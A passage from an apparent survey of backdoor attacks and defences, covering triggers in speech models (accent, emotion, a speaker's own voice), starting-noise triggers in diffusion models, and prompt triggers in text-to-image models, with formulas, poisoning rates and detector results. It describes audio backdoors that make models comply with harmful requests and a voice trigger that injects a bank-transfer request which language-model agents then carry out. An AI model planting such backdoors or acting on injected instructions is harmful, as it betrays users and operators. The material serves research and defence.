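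| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% |

This is the clearest comparison between an added sound and a changed property of speech, because the models, task and filter are the same. Adding a sound t to speech x produces x + t, so a filter that separates speech from other sounds can remove t and keep x. Changing the speed or emotion produces T(x), in which every word carries the trigger, so a filter that keeps the words also keeps the trigger. Point clouds show the same pattern, since deleting isolated points removed an added ball but did not undo a rotation.

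A defender could instead standardise the property, for example by converting every recording to the same speed or pitch. But the defender does not know which property the attacker chose, and the model may need some of these properties, such as emotion, for its normal task.

The volume trigger may have failed because audio models standardise loudness. According to *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they routinely adjust each recording to a common level, which cancels any change in loudness before the model can learn from it. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to audio encoders that respond little to volume.

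The filter's effect on the other triggers also varied by model. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 55% for the speed trigger and from 100% to 35% for the emotional trigger. Deleting pauses changes the rhythm of speech, which may disturb both triggers.

The accent results are weaker than they appear in the table. On AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the models with the accent backdoor complied with 53% of triggered requests. But they refused only 55% of requests without the trigger, so they complied with about 45% of those too. The accent made little difference because the training had damaged their refusals in general. The models with speed, emotion and noise triggers did not have this problem. They refused at least 98% of clean AdvBench requests, and the ASR on triggered ones was at least 98%.

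Lin and colleagues also tried to repair the models by mixing their weights with those of a clean model. This reduced the ASR of the emotional trigger to 1.6% on average, but one of the three models then gave irrelevant answers and refused at most 22% of harmful requests.

### A speaker's own voice

All these attacks require a particular sound or an altered recording. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) instead used a chosen person's ordinary voice as the trigger, so the backdoor activates whenever that person speaks. The attacker fine-tunes the model before the victim uses it and needs only public recordings of the person.

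Speech models learn to transcribe words the same way regardless of who says them, which makes it harder to use a voice as a trigger. The attack therefore has two phases. In the first, the model keeps learning transcription and also learns to tell 251 other speakers apart. In the second, it learns to produce the attacker's output for the target's voice and correct transcripts for everyone else. The main experiments used two minutes of real recordings of an actor and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in the same voice. All success rates come from real recordings made in other sessions.

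The simplest target output was a fixed phrase in place of the transcript. It appeared for 90.2% of the actor's recordings on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet, a speech model from NVIDIA. Other speakers triggered it in 1.7% and 0% of cases, respectively. The attack was less reliable with four other actors' voices as triggers on Whisper-medium, where the average attack success rate ranged from 50% to 68% and varied considerably between training runs.

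Clean performance also suffered. On one set of recordings, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful user would notice. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, were less selective, producing the attacker's phrase for 19% and 26% of ordinary recordings in the same set, so those backdoors would soon become obvious. On Whisper-medium, voices similar to the target's also caused more false activations, up to 10.9% for one actor.

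The first phase had little effect on the success rate for the fixed phrase, but it helped when the output depended on the speaker's words. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to reverse the actor's meaning by adding or removing "not". This worked for 35.0% of suitable recordings with both phases and 12.6% without the first.

Measurements inside the model help explain why. After either kind of training, a simple classifier could identify the target speaker with about 98% accuracy from the final layer of the encoder, the part that processes the sound. But only two-phase training made speaker identity the main difference between recordings in that layer. The team then took 16 recordings that activated the backdoor only in the two-phase model, and copied one late layer's output from that model into the other. The phrase appeared for 12 of the 16, which is direct evidence that the backdoor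 uses this representation.

In another test, the model added a request for a bank transfer to the actor's transcript, which a language-model agent in a simulated environment then received as its user's instructions. Whisper-medium inserted the request in 93.2% of cases. Four agents, GPT-4o and three Claude models, made the transfer for 48% to 82% of those transcripts. Together, these rates imply a transfer for roughly 45% to 77% of the actor's recordings. The paper's abstract reports higher rates, 96.9% for insertion and up to 87.5% for the transfer. The agents received only the transcript, which contained no sign of the trigger.

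A filter has even less to detect here than with a change of pitch, because the recording is genuine and unaltered. Background noise lowered the ASR only from 90.2% to 81.4%, and moderate echo lowered it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, apparently because some of the features that identify the voice lie outside that range.

Two other defences did better. Further fine-tuning on clean speech, even without the target's voice, cut the ASR on Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less. It was less dependable on the smaller Qwen model, where the ASR for one of two actors fell only from 50.9% to 45.7% after fine-tuning on parliamentary speeches. Voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker while keeping the words, cut the ASR to between 0% and 13% on these two models, but the ASR was between 53% and 99% when the attacker had prepared for anonymisation.

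### Testing each recording with two kinds of damage

Audio triggers vary so much that a detector that looks for one kind will miss others. STEP, by Wang and colleagues, instead tests how the model's label for each recording changes when the recording is damaged, as PointCRT does for point clouds. It needs only the model's output labels and some clean recordings for comparison.

The first test, much like STRIP, mixes the recording with other people's speech and flags it if the label rarely changes. The second makes milder changes that leave the words and the speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echo or slightly altering the speed. It flags the recording if the label changes unusually often, which can happen when the changes disable a fragile trigger.

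Wang and colleagues tested STEP on seven attacks against a speaker-identification model. Given a random triggered recording and a random clean one, STEP gave the triggered one the higher score 97.92% of the time on average, compared with 90.39% for STRIP. The gap was largest for two triggers that alter the whole recording, an emotional voice and the echo of a particular room. STRIP's rate was about 76% for both, while STEP's was 97.65% for the emotional voice and 95.67% for the echo.

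STEP missed 4.54% of triggered recordings and wrongly flagged 4.54% of clean ones when its threshold was set to make the two rates equal. At this threshold, a system that handles 1,000 clean recordings a day would raise about 45 false alarms. Each check also takes 26 extra queries to the model. On two simpler networks that recognise spoken commands, the average score fell to about 92%.

None of the seven attacks used a person's unaltered voice as the trigger. STEP's second test might miss such an attack because it relies on the trigger being more fragile than the speech around it, and the voice backdoor on Whisper-medium mostly survived both noise and echo.

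## A trigger in the starting noise of diffusion models

In its simplest form, an image-generating diffusion model takes only random noise as input and gradually turns it into a picture, so an attacker has to put any input trigger in that noise. The target output is a whole image, such as one particular picture of a hat. The attacker is usually a model publisher, and the victim judges the model by the images it generates.

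### How noise becomes an image

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes diffusion models as two processes. The forward process destroys a training image by adding a little Gaussian noise in each of many steps, often 1,000. Gaussian noise is random values drawn from a bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A neural network removes the noise step by step in the reverse process.

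Because Gaussian noise adds up in a simple way, one formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the training image, with pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, and ε is random noise drawn separately for each pixel. The number ᾱ_t falls on a fixed schedule from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains.

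Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is −1.2, at a step where ᾱ_t is 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.32. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and is trained to predict the noise, which is −1.2 for this pixel. A correct prediction is enough to recover the original value, since (−0.32 + 0.72) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise. At each step it subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and in the original version it also adds a little fresh noise. The final image resembles the training images without copying any particular one.

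### Why relabelling is not enough

BadNets relies on wrong labels, but the training set of a simple diffusion model has no labels to change. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) adds that the model's training objective has no explicit input-output pair for an attacker to tamper with.

Adding copies of the hat picture to the training set would not link the hat to a trigger in the noise, because training draws new noise every time it uses a picture. The model would probably generate a hat now and then, whatever noise it started from. Pasting the trigger on training images would not help either, because the model would learn to generate images that contain the trigger.

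BadDiffusion, the attack that Chou, Chen and Ho presented in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022), therefore changes the forward process itself. For poisoned examples, the formula becomes

x'_t = √ᾱ_t · x'₀ + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The first term contains the target image x'₀, which fades as the steps go on. The second term is new and grows as the target fades. It contains r, an ordinary training image with the trigger pasted on by the usual masking formula. The third term is the same noise as before. The table follows one pixel whose value is 0.9 in the target image and −0.5 in the triggered image.

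| ᾱ_t | Weight of target | Weight of triggered image | Weight of noise | Pixel value before noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Adding noise turns a clean image into noise centred on zero, but it turns the target image into noise centred on the triggered image, r. For poisoned examples, the network has to predict the noise plus a multiple of r. Subtracting that prediction during generation removes a little of the trigger at every step and leads back to the target image.

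Training uses the ordinary formula for the rest of the data, so the model still turns ordinary noise into normal images. To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to fresh Gaussian noise and runs the model as usual.

### How a network can notice a trigger in noise

The network can detect a trigger in the noise, even though the noise in each pixel is at least as large as the trigger, because it receives all the pixels at once.

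Suppose the trigger raises each of 100 pixels by 1, which is one standard deviation of the noise. Guessing that the trigger is present whenever a single pixel exceeds 0.5 would be right only 69% of the time. But the average of 100 independent noise values has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1, so the trigger moves this average by ten standard errors. Applying the same cut-off to the average would be wrong about once in 3.5 million cases.

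A much fainter trigger can work if it covers more of the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting each by a tenth of a standard deviation moves a suitably weighted average by about 5.5 standard errors.

BadDiffusion's results with a grey box as the trigger fit this account. Chou and colleagues used a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, to measure how closely the generated images matched the target. When the target was a picture of a shoe, the average score was 0.90 for a box 18 pixels wide and 0.14 for a box 4 pixels wide. With a stop sign as the trigger, the score did not fall steadily as the trigger shrank, so size is not the only thing that matters.

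### TrojDiff: less noise and a choice of targets

In TrojDiff, the attacker mixes the trigger into the starting noise, which becomes (1 − γ)·δ + γ·ε, where δ is the trigger image, ε is the normal noise and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.6, the noise is scaled to 60% of its normal standard deviation and the trigger to 40% of its original values. This keeps the mixture roughly within the model's usual input range, whereas BadDiffusion leaves the noise at full strength and shifts its mean by adding the trigger.

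TrojDiff also requires the attacker to control more than BadDiffusion does, since BadDiffusion works with the model's original generation procedure. TrojDiff's triggered noise needs a separate procedure that adds a correction for the trigger at each step, so the attacker has to control the software as well as the noise.

Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target: a class that the model already generates, a class that it has never seen, and a single image. With a blended Hello Kitty picture as the trigger on CIFAR-10, a separate classifier recognised 90.1% of the generated images as horses, the target class. The classifier recognised 90.0% of real horse photographs, so this was close to the highest rate the attack could have achieved. For handwritten eights, the unseen class, the ASR was 99.3%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces used here at 64 × 64 pixels, the corresponding rates were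 96.9% for smiling, open-mouthed faces with heavy makeup and 99.2% for the eights.

Reducing the Hello Kitty picture's share of the mixture from 40% to 10% lowered the ASR for horses only modestly, to 83.4%. When the trigger was a pure white square with no noise inside it, however, the generated eights often had an abnormal grey square in the same corner, because the model needs random variation in every pixel to produce the many different images in a target class.

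The backdoor hardly changed clean performance. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81, while a clean model with the same amount of extra training scored 4.60.

### VillanDiffusion: one formula for many models

Other diffusion models add noise on a different schedule. Some, known as score-based models, leave the image at full strength and bury it under ever larger noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, cover both types by giving each of the three ingredients a schedule of its own:

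x'_t = a(t) · x'₀ + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

The model under attack determines a(t) and b(t), the schedules for the target and the noise. The attacker chooses c(t), the schedule for the trigger, so that the trigger is absent at the start of the forward process and at full strength at the end. BadDiffusion is the special case in which a(t) is √ᾱ_t, b(t) is √(1 − ᾱ_t) and c(t) is 1 − √ᾱ_t.

Samplers are the procedures that carry out a diffusion model's generation steps. The original sampler is slow and adds fresh noise at every step. Many users prefer faster samplers, most of which add none, and BadDiffusion nearly fails with those. At a poisoning rate of 10%, with the stop sign as both trigger and target, the mean squared error between the generated images and the target was 0.009 with the original sampler. With three faster samplers it was about 0.13, close to the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor.

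Chou and colleagues traced the failure to how much of the network's prediction the sampler applies. A sampler that adds no fresh noise has less noise to remove, so it applies only half as much at each step, and therefore only half of the correction that BadDiffusion trained the network to make for the trigger. VillanDiffusion doubles that correction when the attacker expects such a sampler. The attacker has to guess which kind the user will run, because a model trained for one kind does worse with the other.

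### How much poisoning the attacks need

The poisoning rate BadDiffusion needs depends on how long training lasts. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model with ten combinations of trigger and target, the average similarity to the target was between 0.27 and 0.65 at a poisoning rate of 5%, and between 0.92 and 0.99 at 10%. When they trained a model from scratch for eight times as long, 5% gave a similarity of at least 0.999 for both targets they tried. These results only partly support their conclusion that 5% is enough in most settings.

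The fine-tuned models also scored better on clean images than the public model they started from, with an FID of 7.4 to 11.0 at 10% poisoning, compared with 14.8. This is probably due to the extra training rather than the poison. Comparing them with a clean model given the same extra training would test this, but the paper reports that model's FID as 28.59 and calls it an improvement on 14.8, so the number is probably a misprint. Very high poisoning rates did damage the models whose trigger was a grey box, with FID reaching 55 for one target at 90% poisoning.

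BadDiffusion needed more poisoned data on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 × 256 pixel face images. With a pair of glasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target, poisoning 20% of the data reduced the mean squared error from 0.385 to 0.003, and clean images were slightly better than the original model's. With a grey box as the trigger and a hat as the target, the error was still 0.066 at 20% and reached 0.001 at 30%.

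Chou and colleagues report similar figures for VillanDiffusion. They call a 10% poisoning rate sufficient on CIFAR-10, but for one target the similarity with fast samplers was only 0.64 to 0.75 at that rate and passed 0.9 only at 20%. On CelebA-HQ the attack succeeded at 20%, but the FID on clean images rose by 25% to 85%, which a careful user might notice.

These rates are high compared with those for classifiers. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 poisoned images to reproduce BadNets on CIFAR-10, while a 10% poisoning rate on the same dataset means 5,000. One likely reason is that a classifier only has to learn one label, while a diffusion model has to learn to produce a whole image through hundreds of noise levels. Training picks one noise level at random each time it uses an example, so the model learns only a small part of this process each time it sees a poisoned image.

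### Choosing a better trigger

The triggers so far were arbitrary pictures. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The pattern comes from research on adversarial examples, where a single faint disturbance can make a classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. Han and colleagues found that such a pattern shifts the noise about as much as a visible trigger, and they planted the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's method. They report a higher ASR than earlier attacks at low poisoning rates.

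In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) instead optimise the trigger on a diffusion model. Before any poisoning, they search for a faint trigger that already pushes a clean model's output towards the target image, so the backdoor training has less to change. The attacker can run this search on the victim's model or on a surrogate.

Truong and Le compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a picture of a hat as the target. Here the ASR is the share of generated images that closely match the hat.

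| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, TooBad's ASR was over 85%. With other target images, it was 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. Truong and Le say that earlier attacks typically needed 10%, while BadDiffusion claims that 5% suffices. Both can be true, because an average similarity of around 0.5 can mean that about half of the images match the target and the rest fail. At 5%, VillanDiffusion's models in this comparison had an average similarity of 0.54 and an ASR of 38%. So 5% is enough for the backdoor to appear in a fine-tuned model, and around 10% makes it reliable.

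In the same table, UIBDiffusion had a lower ASR than VillanDiffusion at 5% and 10%, which contradicts the claim that its ASR is higher. Truong and Le were testing a competitor's attack, but they generated its trigger with the settings in the original paper.

TooBad's advantage held on CelebA-HQ. On a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image, TooBad reached an ASR of 98% at 5% poisoning, compared with 32% for VillanDiffusion and 19% for UIBDiffusion. Score-based models were harder to backdoor with all three attacks. On one of them, TooBad needed 30% poisoning to reach an ASR of 84%, and the other two attacks failed completely below 50% poisoning.

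A low poisoning rate matters less here than it does for classifiers, because TooBad, like the attacks before it, changes the forward process as well as the data. An attacker who can do that already controls the training and can poison as much data as they like, although Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually alter only a small part of it. A better trigger still lets the attacker implant the backdoor faster and with less damage to clean images. At 5% poisoning, TooBad came close to 100% ASR after three to five passes through the data, while the other attacks needed 30 to 50 passes at 10% poisoning.

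### Clipping the image during generation

Chou and colleagues also looked for countermeasures. Neuron pruning gave unstable results, but they came across a simpler method, clipping, that worked. At each generation step, the software can estimate the finished image from the predicted noise. Clipping limits the pixel values in this estimate to their normal range, from −1 to 1.

At 20% poisoning, clipping reduced the average similarity to the target from 1.00 to 0.28 for the hat and from 0.996 to 0.33 for another target. The FID on clean images changed by at most about 0.1. Chou and colleagues suspect, but did not show, that clipping weakens the trigger's influence so that generation returns to normal. The remaining similarity was well above the 0.03 to 0.07 of a clean model with clipping, which suggests that the target still appeared some of the time.

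Clipping did much worse in the later VillanDiffusion tests. With most of the fast samplers, it spoiled the clean images and left the backdoor working. However, the two papers may have tested different kinds of clipping. The BadDiffusion paper gives a formula that clips the estimate of the finished image, whereas the VillanDiffusion paper describes clipping the noisy image at every step. About 32% of the values in standard Gaussian noise lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping the noisy image would damage any generation, with or without a backdoor. If the VillanDiffusion tests did clip the noisy image, they don't show whether the original form of clipping works with fast samplers.

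### Who supplies the noise?

Image-generating software normally draws the starting noise from a random-number generator on the user's side, where the attacker has no access to it. Ordinary noise will almost never contain the trigger by accident. Someone who can choose the noise often controls the software too, and could display the hat picture without a backdoor. The attack is therefore largely impractical or unnecessary for plain image generation. This is even more true of TrojDiff, whose attacker also has to replace the sampler.

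The objection is weaker when the model receives an image. In inpainting, a user gives the model a damaged image and asks it to fill in the missing parts. The trigger can be in that image, so a user who downloads a stranger's damaged photograph and tries to repair it could set off the backdoor.

BadDiffusion's training suits attacks on image repair because it centres the poisoned noise on a whole training image with the trigger pasted on it. A triggered photograph with added noise closely resembles these training inputs. Chou and colleagues tested the idea on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images that they had damaged by adding noise or removing lines or boxes. The backdoored model repaired images that had no trigger and generated the target image for those with the stop-sign trigger. In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues obtained the same result with four fast samplers on 1,024 images.

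The experiments used tiny pictures with a digitally added trigger. They did not test whether the trigger would still work if someone resized or compressed the photograph, or if the damage covered part of the trigger. The same weakness should affect other tools that start from a user's picture, such as tools that remove noise from photographs or redraw an image in a new style, provided the trigger reaches the model intact.

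Some uses of a backdoor don't require a victim to supply anything, because the person who planted the trigger also supplies the noise. Chou and colleagues point out that a model's owner could plant a backdoor as a watermark and prove ownership by feeding the trigger to a suspected copy. They also suggest that an attacker could use a backdoored model to produce biased training data for other models. An attacker can reach ordinary users more directly through text-to-image models, because the prompt a user types can contain a trigger.

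## A trigger in the prompt of text-to-image models

A text-to-image model receives a prompt, a short description of the picture the user wants, as well as random noise. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) suggest in *Rickrolling the Artist* that an attacker could get a trigger into the prompt by offering a tool that improves people's prompts, or by posting ready-made prompts online for others to copy. As with attacks on the starting noise, the attacker is usually a model publisher.

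### Three parts and the link between them

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, count 1,066 million parameters in the version they attacked. It has three parts:

- The text encoder (123 million parameters) turns each token of the prompt, a word or a piece of one, into a vector. It comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.
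- The denoiser (859 million) predicts the noise at each step, with the text vectors as an extra input.
- The image autoencoder, which makes up the rest, compresses pictures so that the denoiser can work on a smaller version, and expands the result at the end.

The text influences the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. These layers compare places in the picture with words in the prompt, whereas self-attention in a vision transformer compares patches with one another. As Wei, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the formula is the same as for self-attention, but the queries come from the picture, and the keys and values come from multiplying the text vectors by two weight matrices, W_K and W_V. The softmax gives each token a map of how strongly each place in the picture draws on it. For "a dog on a sofa", the map for "dog" is normally brightest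 where the dog appears.

A backdoor can be anywhere along this path. The text encoder can produce the wrong vector for a prompt, W_K and W_V can map a correct vector to the wrong keys and values, or the rest of the denoiser can learn to generate the wrong image.

### Rickrolling the Artist: a different text encoder

Struppek and colleagues retrained only the text encoder. Their main trigger is a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. People cannot see the difference, but the letters have different character codes, so the encoder receives different tokens. In one example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley, a reference to the "rickrolling" prank in the paper's title.

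The training uses two copies of the encoder. The original, E, stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts the copy, Ẽ, to minimise

d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β · d(E(target), Ẽ(triggered prompt))

Here d measures how much two sets of vectors differ, w is a clean prompt and β balances the two terms. The first term keeps the vectors of clean prompts unchanged. The second makes the vectors of a triggered prompt match those of the attacker's target description. The denoiser receives the prompt only as these vectors, so it draws the target as if the user had asked for it.

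The backdoor can replace the whole prompt with a fixed description, or replace only the word containing the trigger with an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. The attacker needs captions but no images, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single GPU.

Struppek and colleagues measured how closely vectors and pictures matched the target, and did not report an attack success rate. By their measure, the attack still worked with 32 backdoors in one encoder, and the encoder's accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs fell only slightly. The backdoors also worked when they moved the encoder, unmodified, into an image search system. Traces of the original prompt sometimes remained in the picture, and the attribute version of the attack sometimes failed to change how celebrities looked.

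### BadT2I: a denoiser trained on altered captions

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BadT2I, an attack that fine-tunes the denoiser and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Its trigger is an invisible character at the start of the prompt. The attacker controls the training as well as the data, although the title mentions only data poisoning.

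To make the model draw cats instead of dogs, the attacker takes pictures of cats and edits their captions by changing "cat" to "dog" and adding the trigger. The denoiser learns to produce the same output for an altered caption as a frozen clean copy does for the original. It also learns to match the clean copy on ordinary captions, which preserves its performance on prompts without the trigger. This version needs only 500 pairs of pictures and captions, half showing dogs and half cats.

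| Target output | ASR |
|---|---|
| a small fixed picture in the corner | 88.5–98.8% |
| a different object (cat for dog, bicycle for motorbike) | 65.8% and 73.0% |
| a style (black-and-white, watercolour, oil) | 60.1–75.7% |

The FID on clean prompts stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the original model. The corner picture also took the fewest training steps to learn, 2,000 compared with 8,000 for the other two. When Zhai and colleagues put the trigger in front of "puppy", a word that was absent from the backdoor training data, the model drew a kitten. The model had therefore linked the trigger to a change of meaning and not just to the word "dog".

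The corner-picture backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. It disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning data included normal pictures with the trigger at the start of their captions, but a defender would have to know the trigger to do this.

### Personalisation and small edits

Personalisation methods let users teach a model a new object from a few photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) turns two of these methods into attacks by supplying photographs of the wrong object. In its example, several pictures of a Chow Chow teach the model to draw that breed of dog for the phrase "beautiful car". Of the two methods, Textual Inversion learns a vector for a new vocabulary entry and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while DreamBooth fine-tunes the model itself.

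EvilEdit needs neither photographs nor training, because it calculates new values for W_K and W_V directly. *REDEditing* (2025) describes its objective, which in simpler notation is to minimise

‖W·c_trigger − W₀·c_target‖² + ‖W − W₀‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, W is the edited one, and the two c's are the text vectors of the trigger and the target. The first term makes a phrase such as "beautiful dog" produce the keys and values that "cat" used to produce, and the second keeps the edit small. Since both terms are squares, a formula gives the best W. The edit affects any other word in proportion to how much that word's vector overlaps with the trigger's, so the keys and values of unrelated words hardly change.

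BadBlocks fine-tunes 18 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model, in the denoiser's upsampling blocks. On three models the ASR was at least 99.8%, and the FID on clean prompts rose by 0.8 on one and fell slightly on the others. One pass through the training data took 1.4 hours, compared with 7.5 for BadT2I. The target seems to be a fixed picture, because Wu and colleagues measured success by similarity to one. At poisoning rates below 10%, the model still generated the target but with less detail. Fine-tuning more blocks did not reliably strengthen the attack and could weaken it.

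### Rare words, common words and look-alikes

Backdoors in text classifiers often use a rare word as the trigger. Clean training text hardly ever contains the word, so the text doesn't contradict the rule that the attacker wants the model to learn, and few users set off the backdoor by accident. Look-alike and invisible characters have the same advantages and are harder to see. Such triggers appeared first in attacks on text classifiers, and Struppek and colleagues cite one that used invisible characters against sentiment classifiers.

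Common words are harder to use as triggers. When Zhai and colleagues chose "I love diffusion", prompts with only some of these words also produced the target picture. To make the model respond only to the full phrase at the start of a prompt, they had to add clean training prompts that contained parts of the phrase, or the whole phrase in another position.

A text classifier gives one label for a whole sentence, so a backdoored classifier can ignore every word except the trigger. An image usually has to match the rest of the prompt too, or the user will notice that something is wrong. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary people type, such as "beautiful dog", users can activate the backdoor without the attacker's help, but discovery is also more likely. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the change in cross-attention depend on the meaning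 of the prompt.

### The attacks under one protocol

These papers measured success in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran several of the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same target, a cat in place of a dog. GPT-4o, a language model that can also interpret pictures, judged each picture by answering yes-or-no questions about it. In the table, "rest kept" is the share of the prompt's other content that still appears in triggered pictures, and "clean accuracy" is the share of all the prompt's content that appears in pictures made without the trigger.

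| Attack | Part changed | ASR | Rest kept | Clean accuracy | Time | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, fixed description | text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% | 5 minutes | 25,600 |
| Textual Inversion | vector of a new word | 88.7% | 30.3% | 84.3% | 39 minutes | 6 |
| EvilEdit | cross-attention weights | 61.1% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 17 seconds | 0 |
| DreamBooth | denoiser | 51.3% | 60.2% | 70.9% | 44 minutes | 6 |
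| BadT2I, object | denoiser | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% | 3.9 hours | 500 |

Rickrolling loses nearly all the other content because this version is designed to replace the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat". EvilEdit and BadT2I keep the most other content but produce the cat much less often. Targets that don't conflict with the prompt avoid this trade-off. With a black-and-white style as the target, BadT2I reached an ASR of 91.3% and kept 90.7% of the other content.

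The scores depend heavily on which model judges the images. When an ordinary image classifier replaced GPT-4o, EvilEdit's ASR was 37.1% instead of 61.1%. BadT2I's cat-for-dog rate is well below the 65.8% in its own paper, while its black-and-white rate is above the original 75.7%. Differences of 10 or 20 points between papers are therefore weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

The benchmark also includes BiBadDiff, in which the attacker, as in BadNets, mislabels part of the training set but doesn't change the training procedure. When the target was a small picture in the corner of the image, BiBadDiff had an ASR of 34.1% and an FID of 105 on clean prompts, compared with 99.6% and 21 for BadT2I. Lin and colleagues suggest that BiBadDiff did badly because they used realistic captions, whereas its designers had used a short template. Attacking seems much harder for a data contributor than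 for a model publisher here, although the evidence comes from only one weak attack.

Most attacks were less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The ASR fell from 51.3% to 4.4% for DreamBooth, from 40.3% to 8.3% for BadT2I's object version, and from 96.8% to 83.7% for Rickrolling. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer model's more diverse training data. Attack settings chosen for the older model could also explain part of it.

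### Cross-attention maps that look alike

Detectors that examine the starting noise cannot find these triggers, because the noise is normal. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the cross-attention maps instead. With a clean prompt, each word's map follows its own part of the picture. When a trigger forces the model to draw something fixed, the other words lose their influence and all the maps become similar, which the paper calls the assimilation phenomenon.

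The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how far the maps M₁, …, M_L of the prompt's L tokens lie from their average M̄:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

The first test flags the prompt if F is below a threshold. Suppose a prompt has two words and the picture has two halves. If the maps are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each word's map is concentrated on its own half and F is about 0.57. If they are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the maps are nearly the same and F is only 0.07. The second test uses a classifier to analyze how the maps vary together. The team trained the classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts.

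T2IShield detected triggered prompts with an F1 score of 88.9%. The F1 score combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. To locate the trigger, T2IShield generates an image from each half of a flagged prompt, keeps the half that reproduces the suspicious image, and repeats. Four rounds narrow 16 tokens down to one. It located triggers with an F1 score of 86.4%.

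Wang and colleagues tested only Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, both of which can replace the whole picture. Chew and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found no assimilation with Textual Inversion, and Lin and colleagues found none with EvilEdit. When an attack swaps one object, the other words still determine their own parts of the picture, so their maps stay distinct. BadBlocks also weakened the simpler test, whose detection rate for five prompt triggers was 94% to 97% with the ordinary attack but 9% to 11% with BadBlocks.

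Chew and colleagues propose rewriting every prompt before the model receives it, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or altering characters. When Lin and colleagues tried synonym replacement, the ASR of Textual Inversion fell from 88.7% to 40.0% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. It did not help against Rickrolling, whose trigger is a character, and BadT2I's ASR rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. Replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters would be a more suitable defense against Rickrolling.

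### Jumps in the predicted noise

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for triggers by calculating, at each generation step, the mean squared difference between the noise the model predicts and the noise it predicted one step earlier. Consecutive predictions are similar with a clean prompt, but a trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, and the difference jumps at some steps.

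An outside auditor could run this test without the model's weights if the company operating the model shares its log of noise predictions. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to find the normal mean and standard deviation at each step, and flags a prompt if any checked step exceeds the mean by more than a set limit, which ranges from 2.5 standard deviations at the most variable steps to 6 at the most stable ones. A low limit at every step would cause many false alarms, since each extra step checked is another chance to exceed it.

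The table gives the accuracy of three detectors. NaviT2I hides parts of the prompt and measures how much the model's internal activations change in the first step.

| Attack | T2IShield, second test | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 51.1% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
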